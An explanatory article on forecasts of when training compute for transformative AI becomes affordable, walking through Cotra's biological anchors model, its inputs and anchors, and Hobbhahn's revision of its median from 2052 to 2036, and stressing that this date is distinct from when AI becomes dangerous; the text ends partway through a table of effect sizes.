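# When training compute for transformative AI becomes available, and why that is not the date when AI becomes dangerous

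## The dates a forecast can refer to, and the terms needed to tell them apart

Forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often give a single year. In one influential group of forecasts, that year is when somebody could pay for the computation needed to train an AI system that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. These forecasts start from Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report she wrote as an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Her model gave a median year of about 2052. In his 2022 post *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, the researcher Marius Hobbhahn changed several of the model's assumptions and arrived at about 2036.

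Such a year is when a training budget is forecast to cover the price of the compute needed for transformative AI. Readers easily mistake it for the date when powerful AI arrives or when AI becomes dangerous.

### Training, and how to count it

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are large collections of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train a network by giving it an example, comparing its output with the right answer, adjusting the parameters so that it does better on similar cases, and repeating this an enormous number of times. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary of Cotra's model for lay readers, Karnofsky calls training a brute-force alternative to programming. People don't have to spell out how to do the task, but the network needs a great many examples, and processing each one takes computation.

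The unit of that computation is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single step of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast the hardware runs. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) treats FLOP as a stock and FLOP/s as a flow. A chip running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP in a day of 86,400 seconds.

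A small invented example shows how the count works. For language models, *Hugging Carbon* (2026) uses the standard approximation that training compute is about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the word fragments that make up the training text. (The multiplier typically falls between 5 and 8.) A model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens of text then needs

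6 × 10^10 × (2 × 10^11) = 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP.

The chip just described would take about 139 days to do this. A thousand such chips would take three hours and twenty minutes if they wasted no time, though real clusters do waste some. The total amount of computation is the same in both cases, which makes it a convenient quantity to forecast.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the training compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at about 10^23 FLOP. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* cites that report's estimate that the largest training runs of 2025 probably passed 10^26 FLOP. That is a thousandfold increase, or three orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

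Operations also become more productive as researchers find better algorithms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate of about threefold a year, and gives the example that a model needing 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train in 2022 would need only about 1,000 in 2024. At the same rate, the invented model above would need a ninth of its original compute two years later, about 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP. Its developer could instead use the full 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP again to train a better model, which would have needed about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP with the old methods. That last number is the better model's effective compute, meaning its training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a base year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for algorithmic progress both as less compute for the same ability and as more ability for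 the same compute.

Effective compute is harder to measure than a count of operations, and analysts who agree on the count can still disagree about effective compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an estimate that over ten years training compute grew by seven orders of magnitude while algorithms added more than four, which would mean effective compute grew by eleven or more. But the paper's own experiments found that most of the innovations it tested bring only small gains. Other gains depend on the size of the training run, and the measured rate of progress depends strongly on which older algorithm is the baseline.

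### Transformative AI and AGI

These forecasts estimate the cost of training "transformative AI" (TAI), a term Holden Karnofsky set out for Open Philanthropy in 2016. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016) roughly defines TAI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He thought this left a lot to judgement, so he added three more concrete descriptions and counted a system as transformative if it met any of them. One is AI that can do, unaided, all the work of the human scientists behind a technology that drives such a transition. Another is AI that can do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of world wages, at roughly the cost of employing people. The third is an AI-based technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that drives the transition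 by itself.

In an interview with Filan (2021), *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra defined TAI as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that an economy that now doubles about every 25 years would double every two and a half. The factor of ten is modelled on an earlier rise in the growth of world output, from roughly 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% a year after 1850. The world economy now grows by some 2–3% a year, so TAI by this definition means growth of 20–30% a year.

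This is a much higher bar than the word "transformative" suggests to most people. Open Philanthropy published a separate note because, in its staff's experience, most people new to the definition misread it. Open Philanthropy attributes the misreading to talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to a far smaller change.

The 20–30% in the numerical definition is the growth that would follow if people used the software everywhere it was profitable. A program could therefore qualify as transformative some time before anything unusual appeared in the growth statistics.

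Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by what a system can do, usually compared with a person, whereas TAI is defined by its effects. Forecasts often treat the two as the same. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It scores models on ten equally weighted abilities adapted from human intelligence tests. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories. The paper stresses that it measures human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI, and that its score does not directly predict automation. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to the comparison with humans, arguing that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way and so cannot be the standard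 of generality.

Karnofsky meant TAI to be the less restrictive of the two terms. A system that could read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments might speed up technology as much as the industrial revolution did, even if it lacked many ordinary human abilities. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) similarly argues that terms such as AGI and "human-level AI" focus concern mainly on systems that are human-like or sufficiently general. An AGI also need not be transformative. If a laboratory built one and hardly anyone used it, the world economy would keep growing at 2–3% a year.

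### Four events, and a danger date outside the sequence

Between an affordable training run and a transformed economy several things have to happen, and each has its own date.

1. The compute becomes affordable. Some developer could now pay for the training compute that, on the forecaster's estimate, a transformative model needs. This is the compute-availability date. Nobody has to have spent the money, or even to have planned to.
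2. A developer trains the model. Besides the compute this takes researchers and experiments and, as Karnofsky stresses, a way of giving the model a huge number of tries at the tasks that matter.
3. People and firms use it widely. Use can spread fast and still be patchy: Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, put the weekly users of leading AI systems at 700 million or more, with over half the population using AI in some countries and probably under a tenth across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.
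4. The economy changes, with growth at something like ten times its former rate. The outcome may be settled earlier than it is visible. Open Philanthropy suggests that most of the industrial revolution's eventual impact may have been all but guaranteed by 1810, when little of it had yet happened.

Cotra's model forecasts only when the compute will be affordable. According to the summary by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, she asks when an AI project could get enough compute to train a "transformative model", a single model whose many running copies would together have the required effect. Hobbhahn stresses that the method does not predict when anyone will have trained and deployed such a model, or when the economy will have changed.

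Cotra told Filan that she uses affordable compute as a proxy for the arrival of TAI because it is concrete enough to yield a median. She said TAI could come later if developers had the compute but lacked the data or training environments, or sooner if a collection of smaller, specialised models changed the economy before anyone could afford the single large model. The compute-availability date is therefore the date when one particular route to TAI opens, not a strict lower limit on when TAI arrives.

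The sequence does not include a date for danger. The danger date is the first year in which AI can do a particular harm above a stated level, so the term has no meaning until someone specifies both. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use (fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons), malfunctions (unreliable systems, loss of human control over them) and systemic risks such as effects on the labour market. Scams, blackmail and intimate imagery made without consent are already documented, while other harms remain uncertain but could be severe. The danger date for AI-assisted fraud is therefore in the past, even though the world economy has not grown by 20% a year. The danger date for a large-scale loss of human control may be in the future, and people disagree about how far away it is.

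Hobbhahn gives more than $100 billion of economic damage as an example of severe harm. He expects AI to be capable of causing that much damage before it can transform the economy, because he thinks the damage requires a less capable system. Evidence about prices and budgets helps estimate when the compute for TAI becomes affordable, but it does not settle whether he is right.

### What "median 2036" means

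No forecaster knows the year of any of these events. What a careful one can do is spread her belief over many years, in a probability distribution. Suppose an invented forecaster, asked about some event, gives these answers:

| By the end of | Probability that the event has happened |
|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% |
| 2032 | 28% |
| 2036 | 50% |
| 2045 | 70% |
| 2060 | 82% |

The remaining 18% covers everything after 2060, including the possibility that the event never happens. Her median is 2036, meaning that she gives the event a 50% probability of happening by that year. Likewise, her 10th percentile is 2028 and her 70th is 2045. A median is more practical than an average here because "never" is not a date and can't be averaged with the others.

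A median of 2036 can leave a substantial chance that the event comes years earlier. This forecaster thinks there is more than one chance in four that it comes by the end of 2032. She also doesn't consider 2036 an especially likely year. She puts 22% on the four years from 2033 to 2036 together, or between 5% and 6% on each if she spreads it evenly. The median alone doesn't show how unsure she is, because a colleague could have the same median while giving the event only a 10% chance by 2034.

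The early percentiles of a forecast can matter more than the median to someone who has to prepare. In 2016, Karnofsky made a claim only about the early part of the distribution, that TAI had at least a 10% probability of arriving within twenty years. Cotra told Filan that the threshold that mattered most to Open Philanthropy's decisions was whether TAI had a plausible chance, in the tens of percent, of arriving in the next 10 to 20 years.

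The published forecasts are also wide. In Epoch AI's summary of Cotra's results, the probability reaches 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052, and 90% only after 2100. Hobbhahn's version has a median of 2036 and a 10th percentile of about 2025, which means he gave roughly a one in ten chance that somebody could have paid for the compute to train transformative AI by 2025.

Adding a few years to a distribution for affordable compute isn't enough to tell us when a developer will train the model, when the economy will change, or when AI will first be able to do some particular harm. If each of the three steps from affordable compute to a transformed economy took exactly three years, the median and every other percentile would move nine years later. But real delays vary, and they may depend on when the compute arrives. Early compute could coincide with heavy investment and quick adoption, which could shorten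 the delays, or it could leave engineers less time to solve the other problems, which could lengthen them. On his blog, Cold Takes, Karnofsky warns that TAI could easily take much more or much less time than Cotra's model implies, for reasons the model hardly includes.

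## How the biological anchors model arrives at a median year

Cotra gets her median of 2052 by comparing, for each year, the compute needed to train a transformative model with the compute the best-funded developer could buy. She put most of her work into the first quantity, and her probability distribution for it spans more than twenty orders of magnitude. She bases the second on single guesses about budgets, prices and algorithms. According to the Astral Codex Ten review *Biological Anchors*, Open Philanthropy calls her report "informal", and Cotra asks readers not to share its main charts without the text.

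### Sizing the model

Nobody has trained a transformative model, so Cotra starts her estimate of the compute required from the human brain, the one working example of general intelligence. Her central estimate is that a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second. She assumes that a transformative model would need about ten times that, 10^16, in case artificial networks are less efficient than brains.

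She counts these operations per "subjective second", the time a model takes to process as much data as a person takes in during one second. For a language model, that amount of data is three or four words of text, according to Epoch AI, regardless of how fast the hardware processes them.

Cotra next estimates the model's parameter count from its computing speed. A typical network performs 1 to 100 operations per parameter for each input it processes. She expects a model working at human speed to process between one input every ten seconds and ten inputs a second. Multiplying these ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She settles on about 30, which implies roughly 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

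A larger network needs more training examples, which can range from one word to a year of work, and longer examples take far more compute to process. Cotra accounts for this with the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much experience a model must process before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word can be scored after every word. If a model spends a few subjective years trying to prove a theorem before an overseer judges the result, it must process years of experience for each example.

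Her formula for the requirement R is

R = F × H × K × N^α

where F is the number of FLOP per subjective second, H is the horizon length in subjective seconds, and N is the number of parameters. The last part, K × N^α, is the number of examples. Cotra estimates K and α from machine-learning theory and experiments, with central values of about 1,700 and 0.8.

She tries the formula on a model that can learn unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person. She supposes that each example takes one subjective hour (3,600 seconds) and that the network is larger than a bee's brain but smaller than a mouse's, with 10^11 FLOP per subjective second and 3 × 10^9 parameters. It then needs about 6.5 × 10^10 examples, and the total is

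10^11 × 3,600 × (6.5 × 10^10) ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The training run would cost $200 million at roughly 10^17 FLOP per dollar, which Cotra calls optimistic for 2020. Given that cost, she isn't surprised that nobody had built such a model, because it wouldn't be worth much.

### Horizon length, the largest unknown

Cotra calls horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. She finds every value from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible, a range of about eight orders of magnitude. The training compute requirement rises in direct proportion to horizon length.

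Cotra bases her case for a long horizon on how inefficiently neural networks learn. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 3,000 years to read. AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, practised for 400,000 subjective years, whereas human professionals need a few. Cotra thinks a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do, and she doubts that researchers can design such a learning procedure by hand. Training would then have to produce a network with its own efficient way of learning, an approach known as meta-learning. Brains with this ability evolved, but selection depended on whether their owners survived and reproduced, which took months or years. Cotra uses that period as her default for H.

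The horizon could turn out shorter for several reasons. A lot of valuable work consists of small tasks. A model that answers customer-service calls can mostly choose each reply without looking ahead to the end of the call. Human overseers can reward steps that tend to pay off later. Developers can also train a model on single steps of reasoning and chain them together. And a long-term skill may be simple enough to learn from few examples. OpenAI's program for the game Dota trained with a horizon of about two minutes, although a match lasts about twenty, and won largely because its fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

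A real training run would probably mix short and long examples, and the effective horizon depends heavily on the mixture. In one of Cotra's calculations, a fixed share of the training data goes to the shortest tasks, the same share of what remains goes to tasks ten times longer, and so on up to tasks of 32 years. The effective horizon is 15 subjective minutes if the share is 80%, and 4.4 subjective years, about 150,000 times longer, if it is 20%. Nobody had measurements that could settle which share is right, and Cotra reports that differing intuitions about this were an important source of disagreement among the people she talked to.

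Rather than choose one value, she divides the range into three bands and treats each as a separate hypothesis.

### Six anchors and their weights

Three of the six anchors come from the three bands, and the other three come from different biological quantities. All the medians below assume 2020 algorithms.

| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Median, in FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a brain does from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
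| Short-horizon network | Network somewhat larger than a brain, 1 second to 17 minutes per example | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Same speed, but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes; 1 to 32 years per example | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | Network somewhat larger than a brain, 17 minutes to 12 days per example | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | Network somewhat larger than a brain, 12 days to 32 years per example | 10^38 | 15% |
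| Evolution | The computation of all animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of the above | More than the evolution anchor | not estimated | 10% |

Each median comes from a wide distribution. In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, Matthew Barnett estimates that Cotra's combined distribution gives non-negligible probability to everything from about 10^24 to 10^50 FLOP.

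The lifetime anchor is the simplest to calculate. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or 32 years, does 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raises the median a thousandfold to 10^27. One reason is that existing models need far more experience than people do. GPT-3 went through about a hundred lifetimes of reading. Another reason is that babies may be born with knowledge, such as a sense of what faces look like, that a network would have to learn in training.

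She still gives this anchor a weight of only 5%. If it were right, there would be a good chance that some company could already have trained a transformative model for between $30 million and $1 billion. Many companies could afford that, but none had done it.

For the same reason, she trims the low end of all the distributions. She gives zero probability to anything below 10^23 FLOP, the compute used to train AlphaStar, and reduced probability to amounts between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP. This removes about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raises its median to 10^28 FLOP. It removes about 10% from the short-horizon anchor and barely changes the others.

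The genome anchor assumes that evolution searched among compact genomes rather than brains. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes, so a training run that could search the same way would need to learn far fewer parameters. Cotra is sceptical because a mouse's genome is about the same size as a human's. If genome size determined training costs, a model that learned video games as quickly as a person would have cost only two or three million dollars, and she thinks somebody would have made one by 2020.

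Cotra calculates the evolution anchor by multiplying the time since the first neurons (about 10^16 seconds) by the total rate of computation in all animals alive at once. She assumes that the average ancestor computed about as much as a nematode worm, 10^4 FLOP per second, and that 10^21 such creatures were alive at any moment. This gives 10^25 FLOP per second and 10^41 FLOP in total. By this measure, AlphaStar's entire training used less computation than one second of evolution, so the program should be no more capable than the earliest jellyfish-like animals. Cotra takes this as evidence that engineers can do better than natural selection.

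All the anchors also assume that nearly all the training compute goes to running the model, and hardly any to running the world it learns from. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* quotes Cotra as saying that this clearly holds for a model that works only with text, code, images, audio and video. It might not hold for a simulated world rich enough for intelligent animals to evolve in.

Cotra chose the weights by judgement, and she says they depend on intuitions that differ from person to person. She reaches them partly by estimating the probability that a given anchor, or one requiring less compute, would be enough. She puts this at 80% for the long-horizon anchor, though she can see how someone might say a third, and at 90% for the evolution anchor.

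The remaining 10% covers the possibility that a transformative model would need more compute than even the evolution anchor predicts. Cotra considers 25% defensible too. She has no way to estimate how much more would be needed, so in these cases she assumes that nobody develops transformative AI this century, which she calls somewhat conservative. The model's probability of transformative AI before 2100 therefore cannot exceed 90%, however far compute prices fall.

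Starting with the anchor that needs the least compute, the first three weights add up to 35%. The 50% mark falls about halfway through the next one, the medium-horizon anchor, near 3 × 10^34 FLOP. This is approximate because the distributions overlap. At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, that much compute would have cost 3 × 10^17 dollars in 2020. Karnofsky estimates the price of this sort of training at about a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world.

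### From a requirement to a date

The compute becomes affordable as budgets grow and prices fall, while better algorithms reduce the amount needed. For a year y, let S(y) be the most that any developer would spend on one training run, C(y) the number of FLOP a dollar buys, and A(y) the factor by which better algorithms have cut the requirement since 2020. The probability that the compute is affordable by year y is then

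P(y) = Pr[ R ≤ S(y) × C(y) × A(y) ]

P(y) is the chance that the requirement, measured in 2020 algorithms, is no larger than spending times FLOP per dollar times algorithmic gain. That product is effective compute with 2020 as the base year. The median is the year in which P(y) reaches 50%.

Because the three factors multiply, their orders of magnitude add. In an example with invented numbers, the requirement is 10^9 times what the largest budget now buys, a gap of nine orders of magnitude. Each factor doubles every 2.5 years. One doubling is 0.30 orders of magnitude, so each factor adds 0.12 orders of magnitude a year and the three together add 0.36. The gap closes in 9 / 0.36 = 25 years. If one factor stopped growing at the start, the other two would take about 37 years to close it.

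Cotra's own inputs don't all grow at the same rate, and all of them eventually slow down.

Cotra assumes the most expensive training run of 2025 costs $1 billion. According to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Cotra projects later spending by estimating how much companies would pay for a whole AI project and what share would go to the final training run. From this she concludes that spending doubles about every two years until 2040. Growth then slows towards a cap of 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy, which she justifies by pointing to past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* puts 1% of United States GDP at $233 billion in 2021. Once spending reaches the cap, it can grow only as fast as the economy, which Cotra assumes expands by 3% a year.

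**FLOP per dollar.** Cotra assumes that the price of compute halves every 2.5 years and levels off after falling by about six orders of magnitude. Between 2008 and 2018 it had halved only every three to four years. She chose a faster rate because the earlier, faster trend had lasted much longer and continued through more than one change of hardware, and because Nvidia's new A100 chip was a large improvement on its predecessor. She considers her hardware numbers the least robust in the report, especially those for after 2040.

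Cotra based her forecast of algorithmic progress on a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance had fallen by a factor of 44 since 2012. She expects slower progress towards something as broad as transformative AI, so she assumes that the compute required will halve every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, and caps the total reduction. She says that she spent very little time on this forecast.

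A rough hand calculation combining these inputs starts from 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2020, halves the compute requirement every three years to account for algorithmic progress, and doubles spending every two years until it reaches the cap in about 2042.

| Year | Spending on one run | FLOP per dollar | Algorithmic gain since 2020 | Affordable compute, in 2020 terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10^17 | 3 | 10^27 |
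| 2035 | $32 billion | 6 × 10^18 | 32 | 7 × 10^30 |
| 2045 | $470 billion | 10^20 | 320 | 2 × 10^34 |
| 2052 | $580 billion | 7 × 10^20 | 1,600 | 7 × 10^35 |

By 2035 the affordable amount of compute is just short of the short-horizon median. By 2045 it has passed the genome anchor, and in 2046 it passes the medium-horizon median of 3 × 10^34, six years before the full model's median year. The hand calculation should not match the full model exactly, because it leaves out the spread within each anchor and the limits on algorithmic gain. It does show that the curve flattens because spending growth slows, from more than thirtyfold between 2025 and 2035 to less than a quarter between 2045 and 2052.

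### The output and its variants

With Cotra's best-guess inputs, the probability that the compute is affordable is about 8% by 2030, 46% or 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median year is 2052, which she rounds to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. Of the 22% that remains in 2100, she set aside ten percentage points for requirements beyond the evolution anchor. The other twelve come from cases where one of the anchors is right but the compute still costs too much.

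Cotra thinks the curve is probably too early as a forecast of transformative AI itself over the next few years, because obstacles such as regulation could get in the way. She thinks it is probably too late more than fifty years out, because researchers will probably have found other routes to transformative AI by then.

Cotra also ran an aggressive and a conservative version. The conservative version starts with a $300 million training run instead of $1 billion, among other changes, and Barnett puts its median at 2100. An AI-generated abstract of Cotra's report gives 2036 to 2100 as the range around 2052, so 2036 is probably the median of the aggressive version. (Hobbhahn's 2036 comes from his own changes to the model.) Their medians are more than sixty years apart, although both versions use the same method.

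### The objection to single-number inputs

Barnett considered Cotra's report the best work on AI timelines he had seen, but he objected to how it handles the supply of compute. The report gives the compute requirement as a distribution but uses a single number each for the price trend, the spending trend and the rate of algorithmic progress. The final curve therefore leaves out any uncertainty Cotra has about those three numbers. Barnett concluded that the curve is too narrow to represent all the uncertainty about when the compute will be affordable.

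In the toy case, a gap of nine orders of magnitude closed in 25 years with a doubling time of 2.5 years. The same gap closes in 20 years if the doubling time is 2 years, and in 35 if it is 3.5 years, so a forecaster who knew the exact size of the gap would still be unsure by fifteen years. This uncertainty grows with the gap. For three orders of magnitude, the same doubling times give about 7 and 12 years, and for fifteen orders they give 33 and 58. Fixed inputs therefore hide the most uncertainty at the anchors that require the most compute, which largely determine the later part of the curve.

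Barnett also thinks the price forecast is too optimistic. He gives about a 20% chance that hardware progress speeds up and stays fast for decades, and so about an 80% chance that Cotra's forecast dates for hardware milestones are too early. After both corrections, the distribution is wider and later. Before 2020 he had thought advanced AI was very roughly 10 to 100 years away, and the report didn't change his view much.

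A commenter who works in the chip industry gives a reason to distrust long extrapolations. The cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes about twenty-five years to double. If both trends continued from a $17 billion factory in 2020, one factory would cost the world's entire annual output by about 2080. Another commenter replies that each new factory also makes far more chips, so the cost per chip has stayed fairly steady. But that helps only as long as someone can raise the money for the next factory.

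Cotra anticipated part of Barnett's complaint. She describes the supply numbers as "much more tentative and unstable" than her work on the anchors, and she published a spreadsheet so that readers could put in their own. Barnett acknowledges this, and also that she tested how sensitive the results were. A commenter on his post points out that more uncertainty makes early dates more likely as well as late ones, so his argument should raise the probability of transformative AI by 2030. The commenter also suggests that specialised chips and better networking could make the price of compute for large AI training runs fall faster than the price of computing in general, at least for a decade or so.

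The reply about early dates is correct about Barnett's first point, because varying the supply inputs around Cotra's values would add probability to both early and late dates. His second point changes the values themselves, so the net effect on the median depends on whose forecasts of prices and spending replace hers.

Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute tried one such replacement, using forecasts from the institute's 2022 tournament. Just over thirty "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions, answered questions close to Cotra's supply inputs. Their median forecasts implied that the price of compute would halve every 4.1 years, rather than Cotra's 2.5, and that spending on the largest run would double only every 8.4 years. They expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, with a halving time of 1.6 years.

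With these inputs and Cotra's requirement distribution unchanged, the probability falls to about 20% by 2050 and 60% by 2100, and the median moves to about 2090. Spending makes the largest difference. Using the ends of a 90% confidence interval around the forecasters' medians gives a range of 7% to 32% by 2050, compared with Cotra's 46%.

This supports Barnett on how much the supply inputs matter, but it is weaker evidence that Cotra's median is too early. The forecasters' questions did not match her inputs exactly. For example, they predicted retail prices, which Cotra estimates are two to three times what large companies pay, and their question about algorithms covered only image recognition. Some of their forecasts for 2024 had already proved wrong by the time Hadshar wrote. Slower supply also matters much less if the compute requirement is small. Hadshar notes that even the superforecasters'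 inputs are consistent with very early dates if the requirement is at the low end of Cotra's distribution.

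## How changed assumptions moved the median from 2052 to 2036

The superforecasters' inputs moved the median of Cotra's model later by nearly forty years, while Hobbhahn's inputs, from the same year, moved it earlier by sixteen. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, he kept Cotra's method, changed as few parameters as he could, and ran the model again. The difference between his median and Cotra's therefore comes from a short list of inputs, which makes his revision a useful experiment.

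He gives three versions alongside Cotra's original. The best guess uses the values he finds most plausible. The aggressive version leans further toward early dates. The independent impression is his personal view, adjusted for things the model leaves out.

| | Cotra 2020 | Independent impression | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years for better algorithms to halve the requirement | 2–3.5 | 1.3–1.6 | 1.3–1.6 | 1–1.3 |
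| Years for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 | 3 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| Model's computing speed relative to a brain's, in orders of magnitude (median) | +1 | −0.2 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Lifetime anchor | 5% | 10% | 10% | 16% |
| Short-horizon network | 20% | 30% | 24% | 40% |
| Medium-horizon network | 30% | 31% | 35% | 20% |
| Long-horizon network | 15% | 13% | 17% | 10% |
| Evolution anchor | 10% | 5% | 3% | 3% |
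| Genome anchor | 10% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10th percentile | about 2032 | about 2028 | about 2025 | before 2025 |
| Median | about 2052 | about 2041 | about 2036 | about 2032 |
| 75th percentile | about 2085 | about 2058 | about 2052 | about 2038 |

Epoch AI's summary gives Cotra's 10th percentile as 2031 rather than 2032. The anchor weights total 90% in every column, so Hobbhahn kept the 10% that Cotra set aside for requirements beyond the evolution anchor.

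Cotra's three percentiles are 12, 32 and 65 years after 2020, and those in Hobbhahn's best guess are 5, 16 and 32 years after. Hobbhahn roughly halved the wait at each point, which took 7 years off the early percentile and 33 off the late one.

### A model smaller than a brain

Cotra assumed that a transformative model would do ten times as many operations per second as a brain. Hobbhahn assumes it would do about a third as many as a brain, which is 1.5 orders of magnitude fewer than Cotra assumed.

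His reason is that people learn under constraints that don't apply to neural networks. A person takes in only one lifetime of experience, one moment at a time, while a developer can give a network far more data and train many copies in parallel. Hobbhahn thinks human brains are bigger than they would need to be if people could learn this way, because a large brain makes up for scarce experience. Brains also have to run on little energy, which could mean evolution has already made them very efficient. That would count against his argument, but he thinks other readings are possible.

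A 2022 discovery about language models sharpened this disagreement. Cotra had assumed that the number of training examples grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.8. The "Chinchilla" result, named after a language model, was that the two should grow in proportion to make the best use of compute. Cotra took this as a reason for later dates, because she fixes the size of the model from the brain and then works out how much data it needs, and that amount had gone up. Several readers objected that finding a more efficient way to train models can't delay transformative AI. If brains are oversized because an animal would need a longer life to gather more data, then a much smaller network with plenty of data might match one.

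One reply to that argument is that a newborn's brain may already contain much of what was learned through evolution. If so, its training used enormous amounts of data and compute, and brain size was the scarce resource, which is the opposite of what the argument assumes. Another reply is that larger networks learn more from each example. A small network might reach the same skill after longer training but still be worse at learning the next one, and the ability to learn new skills is a large part of what people mean by general intelligence.

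There are arguments for lowering Cotra's ratio and for leaving it unchanged, but none of them gives a specific value, so Hobbhahn's minus 0.5 and Cotra's plus 1 are both judgements.

The change has a larger effect than 1.5 orders of magnitude suggests. In Cotra's formula, R = F × H × K × N^α, the operations per second (F) also determine the number of parameters (N). Cotra explains that in a simple network each parameter does about one multiplication and one addition per input, so a network that does twice as many operations has twice as many parameters. She keeps the ratio between the two fixed. Cutting F therefore cuts N by the same factor, and a smaller N needs fewer examples. With α at 0.8, the requirement varies as F to the power 1.8, and a cut of 1.5 orders in F becomes a cut of

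1.5 × 1.8 = 2.7 orders of magnitude,

or about 500 times. If Hobbhahn left the ratio where Cotra had it, the medium-horizon network's median requirement drops from 3 × 10^34 FLOP to about 6 × 10^31.

This applies to the three neural-network anchors, which together have most of the total weight. The genome anchor takes its number of parameters from the genome, so it falls by only 1.5 orders of magnitude. The lifetime and evolution anchors are based on the computation done by real nervous systems and don't depend on F.

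### Faster algorithms

Hobbhahn has three complaints about Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress. She took her rate from image recognition, while progress in transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, seemed faster to him. She left out what he calls "software for hardware", meaning specialised AI chips such as Google's TPUs and the compilers and programming libraries that help researchers get more performance from a chip. She also did not count improvements made with the help of AI, such as faster ways of multiplying matrices or narrow systems that assist researchers. He calls AI's contribution to its own progress a crucial component of any AI forecast.

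A specialised chip lowers the price of an operation, so a forecaster who counts it under algorithms shouldn't count it again under hardware.

Hobbhahn accounts for all three complaints by changing one number, the time better algorithms take to halve the compute requirement. He puts it at 1.3 to 1.6 years, while Cotra used 2 to 3.5. At 1.45 years, the middle of his range, the requirement falls about 120-fold in a decade, compared with tenfold at 3 years, which is within Cotra's range.

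His number is close to the figures Cotra started from. The image-recognition study behind her forecast gives a halving time of about 16 months, or 1.3 years, according to a passage of her report quoted by Astral Codex Ten. The same source found a halving time of about 13 months for a standard set of optimisation problems between 1996 and 2017, and a review of six other areas suggested 13 to 36 months. Cotra chose slower rates because researchers can work directly on improving an image-recognition score, but not on improving a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement before its total cost fell by half.

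Hobbhahn's best guess in effect accepts the measured rate with little or no reduction. Cotra had said there was "massive room for judgment" here and that many readers would want other values. In its 2026 retrospective, Astral Codex Ten considers this rate the decisive input. It credits Hobbhahn with seeing that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, but points out that he had two more years of data.

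### Slower hardware, a change he later withdrew

Hobbhahn made one change that lengthened his timelines. He expected the price of compute to halve every 2.8 years instead of every 2.5, because he thought graphics chips would improve more slowly in future.

In December 2023 he withdrew it. His argument had relied on how fast chips process 32-bit numbers (FP32). AI developers mostly use shorter formats, which are less precise but much faster to process, and do the calculations on tensor cores, parts of the chip built for the matrix arithmetic in neural networks. Once he took both into account, he found that AI hardware was improving faster than Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

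### The size of each effect

Hobbhahn's post gives the combined result of his changes but not the median for each change alone. The invented example from the previous section can show roughly how much each one matters. In that example, prices, budgets and algorithms each improved twofold every 2.5 years and together closed a gap of nine orders of magnitude in 25 years.

| Change | Gap, in orders of magnitude | Orders closed per year | Years to close |
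|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 0.361 | 25 |
| Requirement 1.5 orders lower | 7.5 | 0.361 | 21 |
| Algorithms halve the requirement every 1.45 years, price of compute halves every 2.8 | 9 | 0.436 | 21 |
| Both | 7.5 | 0.436 | 17 |

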